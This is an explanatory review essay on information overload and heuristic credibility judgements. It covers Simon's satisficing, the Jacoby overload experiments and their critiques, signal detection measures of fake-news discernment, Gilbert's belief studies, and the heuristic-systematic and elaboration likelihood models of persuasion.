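# Information overload and shortcut judgements of credibility: when people check what they read and when they do not

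## The claim and the terms it uses

Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can process in the time they have. Fake news is false content presented as news reporting. Both predate the internet. In 1835 a New York newspaper, *The Sun*, ran six articles about life on the moon. Pennycook and Rand mention this hoax in *The Psychology of Fake News*, their 2021 review of the research, before discussing 2016, when false political stories spread on social media around the US presidential election and the Brexit referendum.

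A common argument joins the two subjects. The internet supplies far more than anyone can evaluate, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a familiar name or a professional-looking page, and the shortcuts leave them open to fake news. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a psychological study, has a compact version: a large volume of information in a short period makes quick, intuitive thinking more likely, and this "could" make people more prone to trust misinformation. The "could" matters, because the argument is really a chain of three claims:

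1. There is more online than anyone can evaluate.
2. People who lack the capacity or the motivation to evaluate something judge it by cues, meaning easily noticed features such as a logo or a job title.
3. Judging by cues lets false content through, so people who reason more carefully resist it better.

Someone can accept the first two claims and still reject the last. People may be overloaded with posts and judge them by their logos, and the logos may be good guides to credibility. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

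### More than anyone can check

Suppose a person scrolls for an hour and spends 15 seconds on each post, which comes to 240 posts. If checking a post (finding the original source and looking for a second report) takes three minutes, checking all 240 would take 12 hours. Checking one post in ten would take 72 minutes, which is still longer than the scrolling.

The result depends heavily on the figure of three minutes. In a pilot study for *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) let people take as long as they liked to decide whether a headline was true. The median decision took 6.9 seconds, a pace at which a person could judge 240 headlines in under half an hour. So the claim about volume is plausible if "evaluate" means "verify", but much weaker if it means "consider for a moment". Ross Arguedas, Badrinathan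 and colleagues (2023) have verification in mind when they write in *Shortcuts to trust* that careful vetting of everything online is often untenable.

The worry is also older than the web. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, quote a 1975 argument that it may be irrational to scrutinise every opposing message received in a day, since doing so would leave no thought for ordinary life. According to Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, the web shifted the job of filtering to readers. When publishing was expensive, a limited number of editors and experts checked much of what reached the public. Now almost anyone can publish, and there is too much for any gatekeeper to vet.

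To support the claim about volume, researchers need to measure how much information reaches people, rather than how much is on the internet, and how long a check takes. Overload also depends on the person. *The bright side of social media information overload for anti-COVID-19 behaviors* gives the classical definition, in which the demand for processing exceeds the capacity to process, and adds that stress, confusion and anxiety contribute to overload. Researchers can therefore measure overload as an amount (posts per hour) or as a feeling (answers to a questionnaire). These measures can disagree, because one person may feel swamped by forty unread emails while another stays calm with four hundred. So a finding that people who *feel* overloaded believe more fake news would not show that the number of posts was responsible.

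### Judging by cues

Credibility is how believable a person finds a source or a message. Metzger and Flanagin treat it as the receiver's perception, so two people can find the same page credible to different degrees. Accuracy is whether the content is right. For example, a clinic's handsome website might still list a dosage that doctors abandoned last year, while a nurse gives the current one in a badly spelled forum post. Most visitors would probably find the clinic more credible, even though the nurse's information is accurate.

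A cue is an easily noticed feature from which people infer credibility. Ross Arguedas and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 232 people in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked how they judge news from sources they do not know. One British participant said of one of his Google results, "That's got lots of figures, so that seems reliable." His cue was the presence of numbers, whatever the numbers were.

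Heuristic processing means judging by a cue together with a simple learned rule. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, list some of these rules: experts know best, consensus implies correctness, and longer arguments are stronger. Shelly Chaiken, who developed the theory, gives an example from her childhood. While her parents were weighing the issues between Kennedy and Nixon, she had already decided that Kennedy was the man to vote for because he looked better.

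Systematic processing means judging a message by carefully examining its content and evidence. Petty and Cacioppo call it elaboration, and illustrate it with a tax reform proposed by the US Treasury Secretary. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys, reworks her own taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. Another favours the plan because of who proposed it, or rejects it because it raises taxes and he opposes all tax rises. Most people fall somewhere between, and Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum from no thought about the arguments to full scrutiny of every one.

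The same feature of a page can be a cue for one reader and content for another. Some of the people whom Ross Arguedas and colleagues interviewed valued data because it let them examine a claim, while the man with the Google results treated the same sort of data as a sign of quality. Heuristic processing is hard to detect from the outside because it depends on how the reader uses the feature. A researcher who learns only that somebody "looked at the statistics" doesn't know which kind of judgement that person made.

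Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that systematic processing is unlikely unless a person has both motivation, which is wanting to think carefully, and capacity, which is having the time, attention and knowledge to do it. A father who reads a warning about his child's medicine after a night shift is motivated but has little capacity. A pharmacist who scrolls past a celebrity's diet tips could assess them but doesn't care to. Even when both conditions are present, people stop once they reach the degree of confidence they want, which the theory calls the sufficiency threshold.

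The claim about shortcuts has two parts. The more modest one is that cues influence how credible people find what they read. Researchers can test this by showing two groups the same post with different cues and comparing their ratings. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that cues shifted perceived credibility by about 0.43 standard deviations among students and 0.21 among other participants.

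The more ambitious half of the claim is that people rely more on cues when they have less capacity or motivation. Showing that cues affect judgements is not enough to establish this. Researchers have to randomly vary the amount of information, the time allowed or the personal stakes, and test whether cues then have more influence and the quality of the arguments less. The meta-analysis suggests that students respond more strongly because they use social media often and see vast amounts of information there. That fits the overload explanation, but students also differ from other adults in age and experience, so the difference between the groups is weak evidence for it.

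### Whether cues let false content through

The last claim in the chain assumes that false content can carry the cues readers rely on. Otherwise, the cues would not let it through. If readers trust only outlets whose names they know, and those outlets are mostly accurate, the shortcut keeps out most fake news, along with some true reports from small outlets. Metzger and Flanagin point to growing evidence that heuristics can work as well as more demanding strategies in some settings.

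There are reasons to think that shortcut judgements of credibility work badly on fake news. Pennycook and Rand define fake news as content that resembles mainstream news on the surface but is fabricated or extremely inaccurate, so readers who go by surface features are judging something made to look credible. Reputation is also a less reliable guide. *How online misinformation works* (2025) describes operators who run clusters of many small websites, so that if critics expose one, dozens of others carry on. Finding out how far a given cue misleads requires comparing how often it appears on true items and on false ones.

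Showing that careful reasoners are better at resisting fake news takes a different kind of evidence. The simplest study gives people a test of analytic thinking, usually the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and checks whether high scorers judge headlines more accurately. A positive result doesn't show that their reasoning made the difference, since high scorers may know more. Experiments that make people think more, or less, about the same headlines give better evidence of whether it did.

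Careful thinking can also be biased, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe people who process information systematically but selectively, attending to whatever supports a position they want to defend. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review of research on health claims, reports that analytic thinking generally improves accuracy, but it also cites studies in which favouring one's own side predicts susceptibility more strongly than cognitive reflection does. Careful reasoning and resistance to fake news therefore have to be measured separately, and resistance is harder to measure than it seems.

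### Discernment and response bias

A test of how well people spot fake news must include true headlines as well as fake ones. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues explain in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that if every headline is fake, a person who answers "fake" to everything gets a perfect score. The test must also separate discernment from response bias. Discernment is how well a person tells true items from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call items true, or to call them false, regardless of which they are.

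Suppose two imaginary readers each see 10 true and 10 false headlines. Reader A accepts 8 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones. Reader B accepts 5 of the true ones and 1 of the false ones. Both judge 14 of the 20 headlines correctly. They also score the same on the simplest measure of discernment, which is the acceptance rate for true headlines minus the rate for false ones (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for B). But A leans toward believing headlines and accepts four times as many false ones as B, who leans toward doubting them and rejects half of the true ones.

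Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, supplies a measure for each tendency. It assumes that every headline gives the reader some impression of truthfulness. The impressions vary, and they form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for true headlines sitting higher on the scale. The reader sets a bar somewhere on that scale and accepts whatever clears it. Discernment is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and response bias is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are:

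d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Hits are the share of true headlines that the reader accepts, and false alarms are the share of false headlines that the reader accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84, z(0.4) is about −0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A negative c means that the reader sets a low bar and leans toward believing, while a positive c means that the reader sets a high bar and leans toward doubting.

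| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False headlines accepted | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Difference in acceptance rates | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d' (discernment) | 0.84 + 0.25 ≈ 1.10 | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 |
| c (response bias) | −(0.84 − 0.25) / 2 ≈ −0.29 | −(0 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.64 |

The readers tie when we subtract acceptance rates, but reader B has the higher d'. The two measures differ because equal steps in acceptance rates are not equal steps along a bell curve. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 covers more distance along the curve than going from 0.4 to 0.8. But if B had accepted one more false headline, B's d' would have dropped to 0.84, well below A's. Twenty headlines are too few to rank two people, and real studies average over hundreds.

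Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people who take a memory test for faces. One has no bias towards either answer and gets 84% right. The other says "seen before" far too readily and gets 74%. Both have a d' (the theory's measure of how well someone tells old faces from new ones) of 2.0. On this theory they recognise faces equally well, and the ten-point gap comes entirely from how readily each says "seen before".

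In many fake-news experiments, people rate headlines on a scale instead of answering yes or no, and researchers subtract the average rating of false headlines from the average rating of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, calculated this difference for a seven-point scale while holding underlying discernment fixed at one standard deviation. The difference is about 1.00 if people use the whole scale but 2.18 if they mostly answer 1 or 7, even though they are no better at telling true from false. Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which hardly changes in such cases. It is roughly the chance that a random true headline seems truer to the reader than a random false one.

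Separating discernment from response bias changes what a finding means. Pennycook and Rand report that people believe news that suits their politics more than news that doesn't. The extra belief goes to true and false stories alike, and people are slightly better at telling them apart when the news suits them, so the finding doesn't show poorer discernment. In their main experiment, Sultan and colleagues used the signal detection approach and found that a six-second limit lowered discernment but left response bias about the same. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, also measured the two separately in a survey across 19 countries about claims on Russia's war against Ukraine.

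## 1955 to 1993: limited attention and the first overload experiments

The idea that people take shortcuts because their minds have limits owes much to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Economists of the 1950s usually assumed that a decision-maker knows the options and their outcomes and works out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted theories of choice to treat the limits of the mind like those of the body, since the amount an animal can compute restricts what it can do just as its top speed does.

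### Stopping at good enough

One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and offers come in one at a time. The seller takes the first offer that reaches that price and never finds out whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000. Simon borrowed the psychologists' term "aspiration level" for the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. He soon named the strategy of taking the first satisfactory option "satisficing".

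In an appendix, Simon also worked out the seller's best possible strategy. As a small example, suppose the house must be sold within three days, and each day brings one offer of $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse $14,000 and accept $18,000 ($16,000 is a tie), which makes the last two days together worth about $16,670. On the first day the seller should accept only $18,000. This rule is easy to follow, but to work it out the seller must know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Simon's ordinary seller does without probabilities, starts with a high price, and adjusts it as offers come in.

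Stopping early greatly reduces the work of a search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position in chess can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly winning line, rather than the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so most searches eventually end. Chaiken's sufficiency threshold applies a similar idea to belief.

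On this account, people take shortcuts mainly because their mental capacity is limited, rather than because they are stupid. Even a chess grandmaster can't examine 10²⁴ variations, and someone with twice the brainpower might search for longer but would still have to stop. This doesn't show that any particular stopping rule is good. Simon thought the method was good enough for practical purposes provided that people set the minimum standard "reasonably", and a reader who accepts any article with a tidy layout may have set it far too low.

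### Attention as the scarce resource

By 1971 Simon had turned from computing power to attention. In a lecture on the design of organisations, he described how his neighbours bought their daughter a pair of rabbits at Easter. One was male and the other female, so the neighbourhood soon had many rabbits and little lettuce. Simon argued that information uses up attention in the same way. The blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) reprints the passage, including its best-known line, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

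Another blog post, Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018), credits Simon with moving the discussion from the supply of information to the attention of the people who receive it. Any new service that delivered more information would help people who lacked it, but people short of attention benefit only if the service takes in more than it passes on, a point Simon made about computers in organisations. An editor who reads fifty stories and prints five saves her readers' attention, while an app that forwards all fifty with comments attached uses up more of it.

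Economists later turned the idea into formal models under the name rational inattention. Christopher Sims, who developed the approach, set it out in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). He measured attention in bits, the unit of information theory. Finding out whether a headline is true takes one bit if the reader thinks true and false equally likely, but only about 0.47 bits on average if the reader is already 90% sure. People can process only a limited number of bits and do best to use them where they improve decisions most. It is therefore best to ignore information when the benefit of processing it doesn't justify the attention required.

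Suppose a reader can check any story in 3 minutes, always gets the right answer, and would give up 20 minutes to avoid believing a false one. If 5% of an outlet's stories are false, believing them unchecked is equivalent to losing an average of 1 minute per story (0.05 × 20), so checking isn't worth the time. If 40% are false, the average loss is 8 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. The break-even point is 15%. A familiar name is useful because it helps her recognise outlets whose stories she can reasonably believe without checking.

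But she has to know that the figure is 5% and not 40%. Simon raised this difficulty in 1955, when he wrote that people generally don't know what it would cost them to search further. Rational inattention explains well why a sensible person ignores a lot, but it is a poorer description of someone on an unfamiliar website who doesn't know how often the site is wrong.

### The detergent experiment

Simon's argument implies that people stop before they have looked at everything, but not that extra information makes their decisions worse. That stronger claim is what most people mean by overload. The consumer researchers Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn tested it in 1974 by asking students to choose between brands of laundry detergent.

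Sakai's Japanese article on how consumers use information, *消費者の情報行動と意思決定* (1983), describes the design. Each student saw 4, 8 or 12 brands with 2, 4 or 6 pieces of information about each, which made nine groups of 17 students. After seeing all the information, each student picked the brand that best met their needs.

There is no best detergent for everybody, so the researchers worked out a best brand for each student. The student rated how important each attribute was, rated an imaginary ideal brand, and then rated the brands on offer. For each brand the researchers calculated its distance from the ideal:

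D = sum over all attributes of (importance × |ideal rating − actual rating|)

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the student had picked the brand with the smallest D. For example, a student might give cleaning power an importance of 5 and mildness an importance of 2, and her ideal brand might score 7 on cleaning power and 4 on mildness. A brand she rates 6 on cleaning power and 1 on mildness has a D of 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. A brand she rates 4 on both has a D of 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 15. If she chose the second brand, the researchers would count that as a mistake.

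Jacoby and his colleagues measured the total amount of information by multiplying the number of brands by the number of attributes, which gave totals from 8 items (4 × 2) to 72 (12 × 6). At 8 items, 2 of the 17 students chose correctly. The average rose to 8 students at 24 items, then fell to 4 at 72 items. They concluded that people decide best with a certain amount of information and do worse with either more or less. Participants who received more information nevertheless felt more satisfied and less confused. A follow-up with 192 housewives, *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby, Speller and Berning, 1974), tended to confirm the limit.

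### Did more information help?

J. Edward Russo replied within the year, in an article with the title *More Information Is Better*. The trouble is that a single total hides which kind of information is growing. The full results of the first experiment show the difference:

| Correct choices, out of 17 per group | 4 brands | 8 brands | 12 brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attributes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 attributes | 6 | 6 | 5 |
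| 6 attributes | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Total, out of 51 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Expected from guessing, out of 51 | 12.75 | 6.4 | 4.25 |

Students chose better when they knew more about each brand. The number of correct choices rose from 10 out of 51 with two attributes to 17 with four and 23 with six. Adding brands lowered the number of correct choices, but as Sakai points out, it also lowers the chance of guessing correctly, from 25% with four brands to 8.3% with twelve. The students were right about 1.5 times as often as guessers with four brands and 3.3 times as often with twelve.

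The peak at 24 items also looks odd. It averages a group with four brands and six attributes, in which 11 students were right, and a group with twelve brands and two attributes, in which 5 were right. Both groups received the same amount of information, so the amount can't explain the gap. Extra attributes go with worse choices only in the table's column for twelve brands, where the drop is one student.

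In groups of 17, the choices of one or two students can create an apparent pattern. In the smallest condition, only 2 students chose correctly, whereas guessing would have produced about 4. Malhotra, Jain and Lagakos reanalysed the data in 1982 and also found that the data didn't support the overload hypothesis.

The word "correct" is also a problem because the distance D assumes that a shopper weighs every attribute and adds up the results. Sakai describes a 1975 experiment in which Peter Wright gave people four attributes and either 2, 6 or 10 options. With more options, people used simpler rules more often, and their choices fitted those rules more accurately. One such rule is to compare brands on the most important attribute and look at the next one only to break a tie. Another, close to Simon's aspiration level, is to set a minimum for every attribute and drop any brand that falls below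 one. A student who followed either rule perfectly could still make a choice that was wrong by Jacoby's measure.

People also choose how much information to look at. Staelin and Payne (1976) let participants collect as many pieces as they liked. On average, participants took 12.6 pieces when 16 were available (79%) and 52.6 when 144 were available (37%). Newman and Staelin studied choices outside the laboratory in 1972, when they interviewed 653 households about recent purchases of cars and appliances. Of these households, 14% had used none of the usual sources of information (advertisements, articles, friends or salespeople) and another 30% had used only one.

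Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer Choice and Information*, ran experiments on this kind of selection and found that people were good at screening out irrelevant information. Overload showed up only weakly, when many attributes mattered to the person and information was available on all of them. Jacoby himself came round to a similar view in 1984, writing that consumers can be overloaded but generally won't be, because they stop well before that point. An experiment that puts all the information in front of people keeps them from stopping early, as they would in a shop.

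The defence can fail. In a 1982 experiment, Malhotra found that people were overloaded once they had ten or more options, or fifteen or more attributes, which is beyond most of the range Jacoby had tested. In 1987 Keller and Staelin separated the quantity of information from its quality and concluded that consumers can't shield themselves when too much is readily available. Critics replied in *Information Overload and Nonrobustness Linear Models* that relating quality to quantity was worthwhile, but that the data did not unambiguously demonstrate overload. So there is decent evidence that overload can happen, but much less that it happens with the amounts of information people ordinarily take in.

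### The inverted U

Despite these disputes, the hump in Jacoby's results became the standard picture of overload. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, describe it as an inverted U, in which decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then performance declines rapidly. Their review, which appeared in a journal version in 2004, covers 97 articles from accounting, marketing, organisation science and information systems. They call the curve controversial but "finally confirmed", and list Russo and Malhotra among the doubters.

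Eppler and Mengis's review does not confirm the curve it presents. They picked articles in which overload was a dominant subject and summarised the conclusions, but didn't pool the results to estimate the size of the effect. Their curve is a schematic drawing with no numbers on either axis. They trace it to a 1967 book by Schroder, Driver and Streufert, but the research behind that book measured something else. In a 1965 experiment, Streufert and Schroder had teams play a tactical game about invading an island and counted how many of each team's decisions built on one another. That number rose and then fell as more information arrived, but it did not measure whether the invasion succeeded.

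Accounting researchers have tested the curve more directly, often by asking people to predict from financial figures which companies will go bankrupt. Casey (1980) found that predictions improved when people received the balance sheet and income statement as well as financial ratios. Adding the notes to the accounts did not improve predictions further or make them significantly worse. Other experiments found lower accuracy at high loads, and the experiments as a whole lean that way. They show more consistently that people use a smaller share of the information as the amount grows, as Simon would have predicted. This need not make their predictions less accurate.

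Research on choice overload, the idea that too many options put people off choosing or leave them less satisfied, has had a similar history. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 experimental conditions and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) pooled a larger set and argued that the effect appears under some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. These analyses are more about motivation and satisfaction than the quality of decisions, so they bear on the inverted U only indirectly.

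Some version of the curve must be right, because nobody can choose well with no information, and if people must read everything in a fixed time, extra pages will eventually take time away from the useful ones. The review literature gives no general answer about where the peak lies or whether people who can skip material and stop reading ever reach it. Experiments with crowded news feeds, which began much later, are closer to reading online.

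### Believing a statement in order to understand it

Overload may lead a shopper to buy the wrong detergent. In the early 1990s the social psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggested that people short of mental capacity may also believe things they have been told are false. Persuasion researchers already used distraction to study how people weigh arguments, and Gilbert used it to test two old accounts of belief. In the first, which he attributed to Descartes, we understand a claim and then decide whether to accept or reject it. In the second, which he attributed to Spinoza, we accept a claim as we understand it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort.

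The two accounts make different predictions about interruptions. If Descartes was right, an interruption should leave people confused about true and false claims alike. If Spinoza was right, people should still believe the true claims, because they accepted them at the start, but they should also believe some false ones because they were interrupted before rejecting them.

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Krull and Malone had students learn supposed Hopi words from statements like "A monishna is a star". Shortly after each statement, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, a tone then interrupted the students, who had to press a button. Later they had to say which statements had been true. Without an interruption, they correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false statements. With one, they correctly identified 58% of the true statements but only 35%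 of the false ones. They also remembered more of the false statements as true (33%, up from 21%), but didn't remember more of the true statements as false.

A second paper, *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, tested how false statements affect the judgements of distracted readers. Students read reports of robberies as the text moved across a screen, knowing that black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made the crime seem either worse or milder. Some students also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. These distracted students recommended about 11 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about 6 when they made it seem milder. Students without the digit task recommended about 7 and 6 years, so they had largely managed to discount the false statements.

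Taken literally, the Spinozan reading would make overload a direct cause of false belief, since a busy person would go on believing whatever they had just read. Later experiments narrowed the claim. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) noted in *Believe It or Not* that finding out "a monishna is a star" is false tells you almost nothing, whereas finding out that a certain woman does not own a television tells you something unusual about her. When false statements were informative in this way, interruptions did not lead people to remember them as true.

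Prior knowledge also protects people from believing falsehoods. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, used statements that participants could judge from what they already knew, such as "soft soap is edible". People rejected such falsehoods quickly, even while doing a second task. The Hopi vocabulary had been a special case, because the students knew nothing that would contradict it. A false story about a little-known politician in another country is closer to the Hopi case, because most readers know too little to reject it.

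Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) directly challenged the Spinozan account in *Spinoza's error*. They presented trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time, and told some participants in advance which source was which. Those participants remembered the sources of true and false statements equally well, and better than participants who were not told. If people marked only false statements and left everything else as believed, memory for the two should have differed. The result suggests that people can record both "true" and "false" when they know how reliable a source is before they read.

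Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) used crime reports like Gilbert's and found that statements participants knew to be false affected their memory and the prison sentences they gave, even when nothing distracted them. A pull towards belief therefore seems to exist without overload.

All of these studies of Gilbert's effect have limited relevance to fake news. In the original experiments, a label or a colour marked which statements were false, and the difficulty was remembering this. Someone who sees a fact-checker's warning on a post while doing several other things is in a similar position. But most people who encounter a false story get no warning, so they first have to look closely enough to doubt it.

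## 1976 to 2017: when people weigh arguments and when they use shortcuts

Psychologists of persuasion were studying what makes people look closely at a message well before Gilbert began his experiments, but for a long time their results conflicted. Some experiments found, as one might expect, that experts persuaded people better than novices, others found no difference, and a few found that experts did worse. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo recall that nearly every variable researchers had studied increased persuasion in some situations and decreased it in others.

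Two theories helped organize these results. Chaiken published the first version of the heuristic-systematic model in 1980, and Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model between 1977 and 1986. Research on online credibility drew on both for the idea that people need motivation and capacity to evaluate information carefully.

### Distraction can help a bad argument and hurt a good one

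In 1964 Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby showed college fraternity members a film of a speaker attacking fraternities. Other members heard the same speech while watching a funny, unrelated film, and they tended to be more convinced. The usual explanation was that people silently argue against a message they dislike, and that distraction keeps them from doing so.

Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock noticed a further consequence of this explanation. If distraction interrupts whatever a person would otherwise have been thinking, it should make listeners more likely to agree with weak arguments, which mostly provoke objections, and less likely to agree with strong ones, which mostly provoke agreement. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), they had students listen to a message with strong or weak arguments while keeping track of flashes on a screen. As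 the flashes became more frequent, support for the weak message rose and support for the strong message fell.

If overload works like those flashes, it makes people less sensitive to the difference between a good case and a bad one, rather than more inclined to believe things in general. However, Gilbert's busy students did lean towards belief, so the two lines of research don't fully agree. The 1976 experiment also did not show what distracted people rely on instead of the arguments, because Petty, Wells and Brock did not vary any cue.

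### Chaiken's students and the likeable administrator

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) varied both a cue and the arguments. Students at the University of Massachusetts believed they had signed up for two sessions and would discuss a topic in a group at the second. Each student read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss the topic they had read about, so they had a reason to get it right. The others expected to discuss a different topic.

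The cue was how likeable the administrator seemed. Before turning to the topic, the interviewer asked the administrator how he liked working with undergraduates. In one version he said he enjoyed it and found them responsible and mature, and in the other he said the opposite. The administrator then gave either two or six arguments for his position.

The students marked their opinions on a 15-point scale. Those who expected to discuss the topic moved about 1.7 points further towards the administrator's view after six arguments than after two, and 0.6 points further if he was likeable. Students with nothing at stake moved about 0.8 points further after six arguments and 1.4 points further if he was likeable. Chaiken had predicted this pattern, and textbooks often present it as the first demonstration of the two kinds of processing.

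The statistics were weaker than this makes them sound. The differences of 1.7 and 1.4 were each significant and the smaller ones, 0.8 and 0.6, were not, but that doesn't show that the stakes changed anything. To show that, the gaps between 1.7 and 0.8 and between 1.4 and 0.6 would have to be larger than chance would produce, and neither was. If the stakes had made no difference, gaps at least that large would still have turned up about one time in four (p = .24 and p = .25). Chaiken reported this in 1980, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood leave it out when they retell the experiment.

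Other measures were also consistent with her prediction. Students with something at stake spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments. About ten days later, a caller who claimed to be running a campus survey asked the students for their views again. Those with something at stake had hardly changed their minds since the experiment. Among those with nothing at stake who had read the likeable administrator's message, the original shift in opinion had shrunk by more than a third, from 2.59 points to 1.65.

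Chaiken then ran a second experiment with 80 students in Toronto, who read that a trimester system might arrive in either 1981 or 1985. They received either one argument from a likeable speaker or five from an unlikeable one. Students whom the change would not affect for years moved 4.68 points for the likeable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikeable one. The order reversed among students whom it would affect soon (2.78 and 3.73), though that difference alone could easily be chance. This time the stakes significantly changed the pattern. But the likeable speaker always gave the shorter case, so the experiment can't separate the speaker's effect from that of the arguments.

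### Crossing strong arguments with an expert source

Varying the number of arguments also caused a problem, because a student who thinks about none of them can still see that there are six and conclude that the position must have some merit. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed this out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, so they gave everyone eight arguments and varied the quality instead.

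The 145 students at the University of Missouri believed they were rating the sound quality of taped policy statements. Each heard a strong or weak version of a proposal that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The strong version relied on data, such as evidence that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as the story of a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half of the students were told that the tape drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and half that it drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. Some were told that the exam would begin the next year, and others that it would begin in ten years, when everyone in the room would have left.

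Crossing the arguments with the source matters because agreement alone reveals very little. If a student hears a good case from a Princeton professor and agrees with it, she may have weighed the case or she may have trusted the professor. The other combinations separate the two explanations. Someone who judges by content will accept the strong case even when it comes from a high-school class, and reject the weak case even when it comes from Princeton. Someone who judges by the cue will do the opposite. The average attitudes, in standard deviations, were as follows:

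| | Princeton professor's commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the students themselves, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 and the better source added about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the difference was about 0.3 for the arguments and 0.7 for the source. The stakes significantly changed both effects, which Chaiken's first experiment had not shown. Even the students with little at stake leaned slightly towards the better arguments, so the change was one of degree.

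How far the students agreed depended on what they thought of the arguments as they heard them, and hardly at all on how many they could remember.

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments with a pretest, counting an argument as "strong" if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and "weak" if it prompted mostly objections. A strong argument is therefore one that convinces people who think about it, and an invented statistic might do that very well. There is also no correct answer about whether students should sit a final exam, and Petty and Cacioppo accept that attitudes cannot be correct in any absolute sense. The experiment is good evidence about when people weigh arguments, but much weaker evidence that weighing them would protect anyone from a well-made false story.

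The 1981 results also fit another explanation. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 for those who heard the weak ones. The speaker's actual credentials made less difference (6.8 against 5.7). *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* proposes that people sometimes examine the arguments first, infer from them that the speaker knows the subject, and then apply the rule that experts are usually right. If this happened in the 1981 study, some of the people who appeared to be judging by content were using a shortcut at the last step, after thinking about the arguments.

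### Where the two models part

Both models explain the 1981 results in much the same way. Petty and Cacioppo call careful scrutiny of the arguments the central route to persuasion, and they call everything that changes attitudes without such scrutiny the peripheral route. The central route corresponds closely to Chaiken's systematic processing, but the peripheral route covers more than her heuristic processing. In her model, a learned rule affects a judgement only if people call it to mind and consider it reliable. The peripheral route also includes effects that involve no rule, such as the finding that people agree more with what they read while eating a snack.

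A more important difference is whether the two kinds of processing can run together. Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that they can, so a reader may study a medical report closely and still give it some extra credit because a famous hospital published it. They add that the elaboration likelihood model, a rival to Chaiken's, treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. That goes further than Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 account, which describes a gradual trade-off in which cues become relatively less important as people scrutinise the arguments more. The two sides still disagree about what happens when scrutiny is highest. Chaiken expects cues to have some added effect then, at least when they agree with the arguments, while Petty and Cacioppo expect them to count for little as simple cues.

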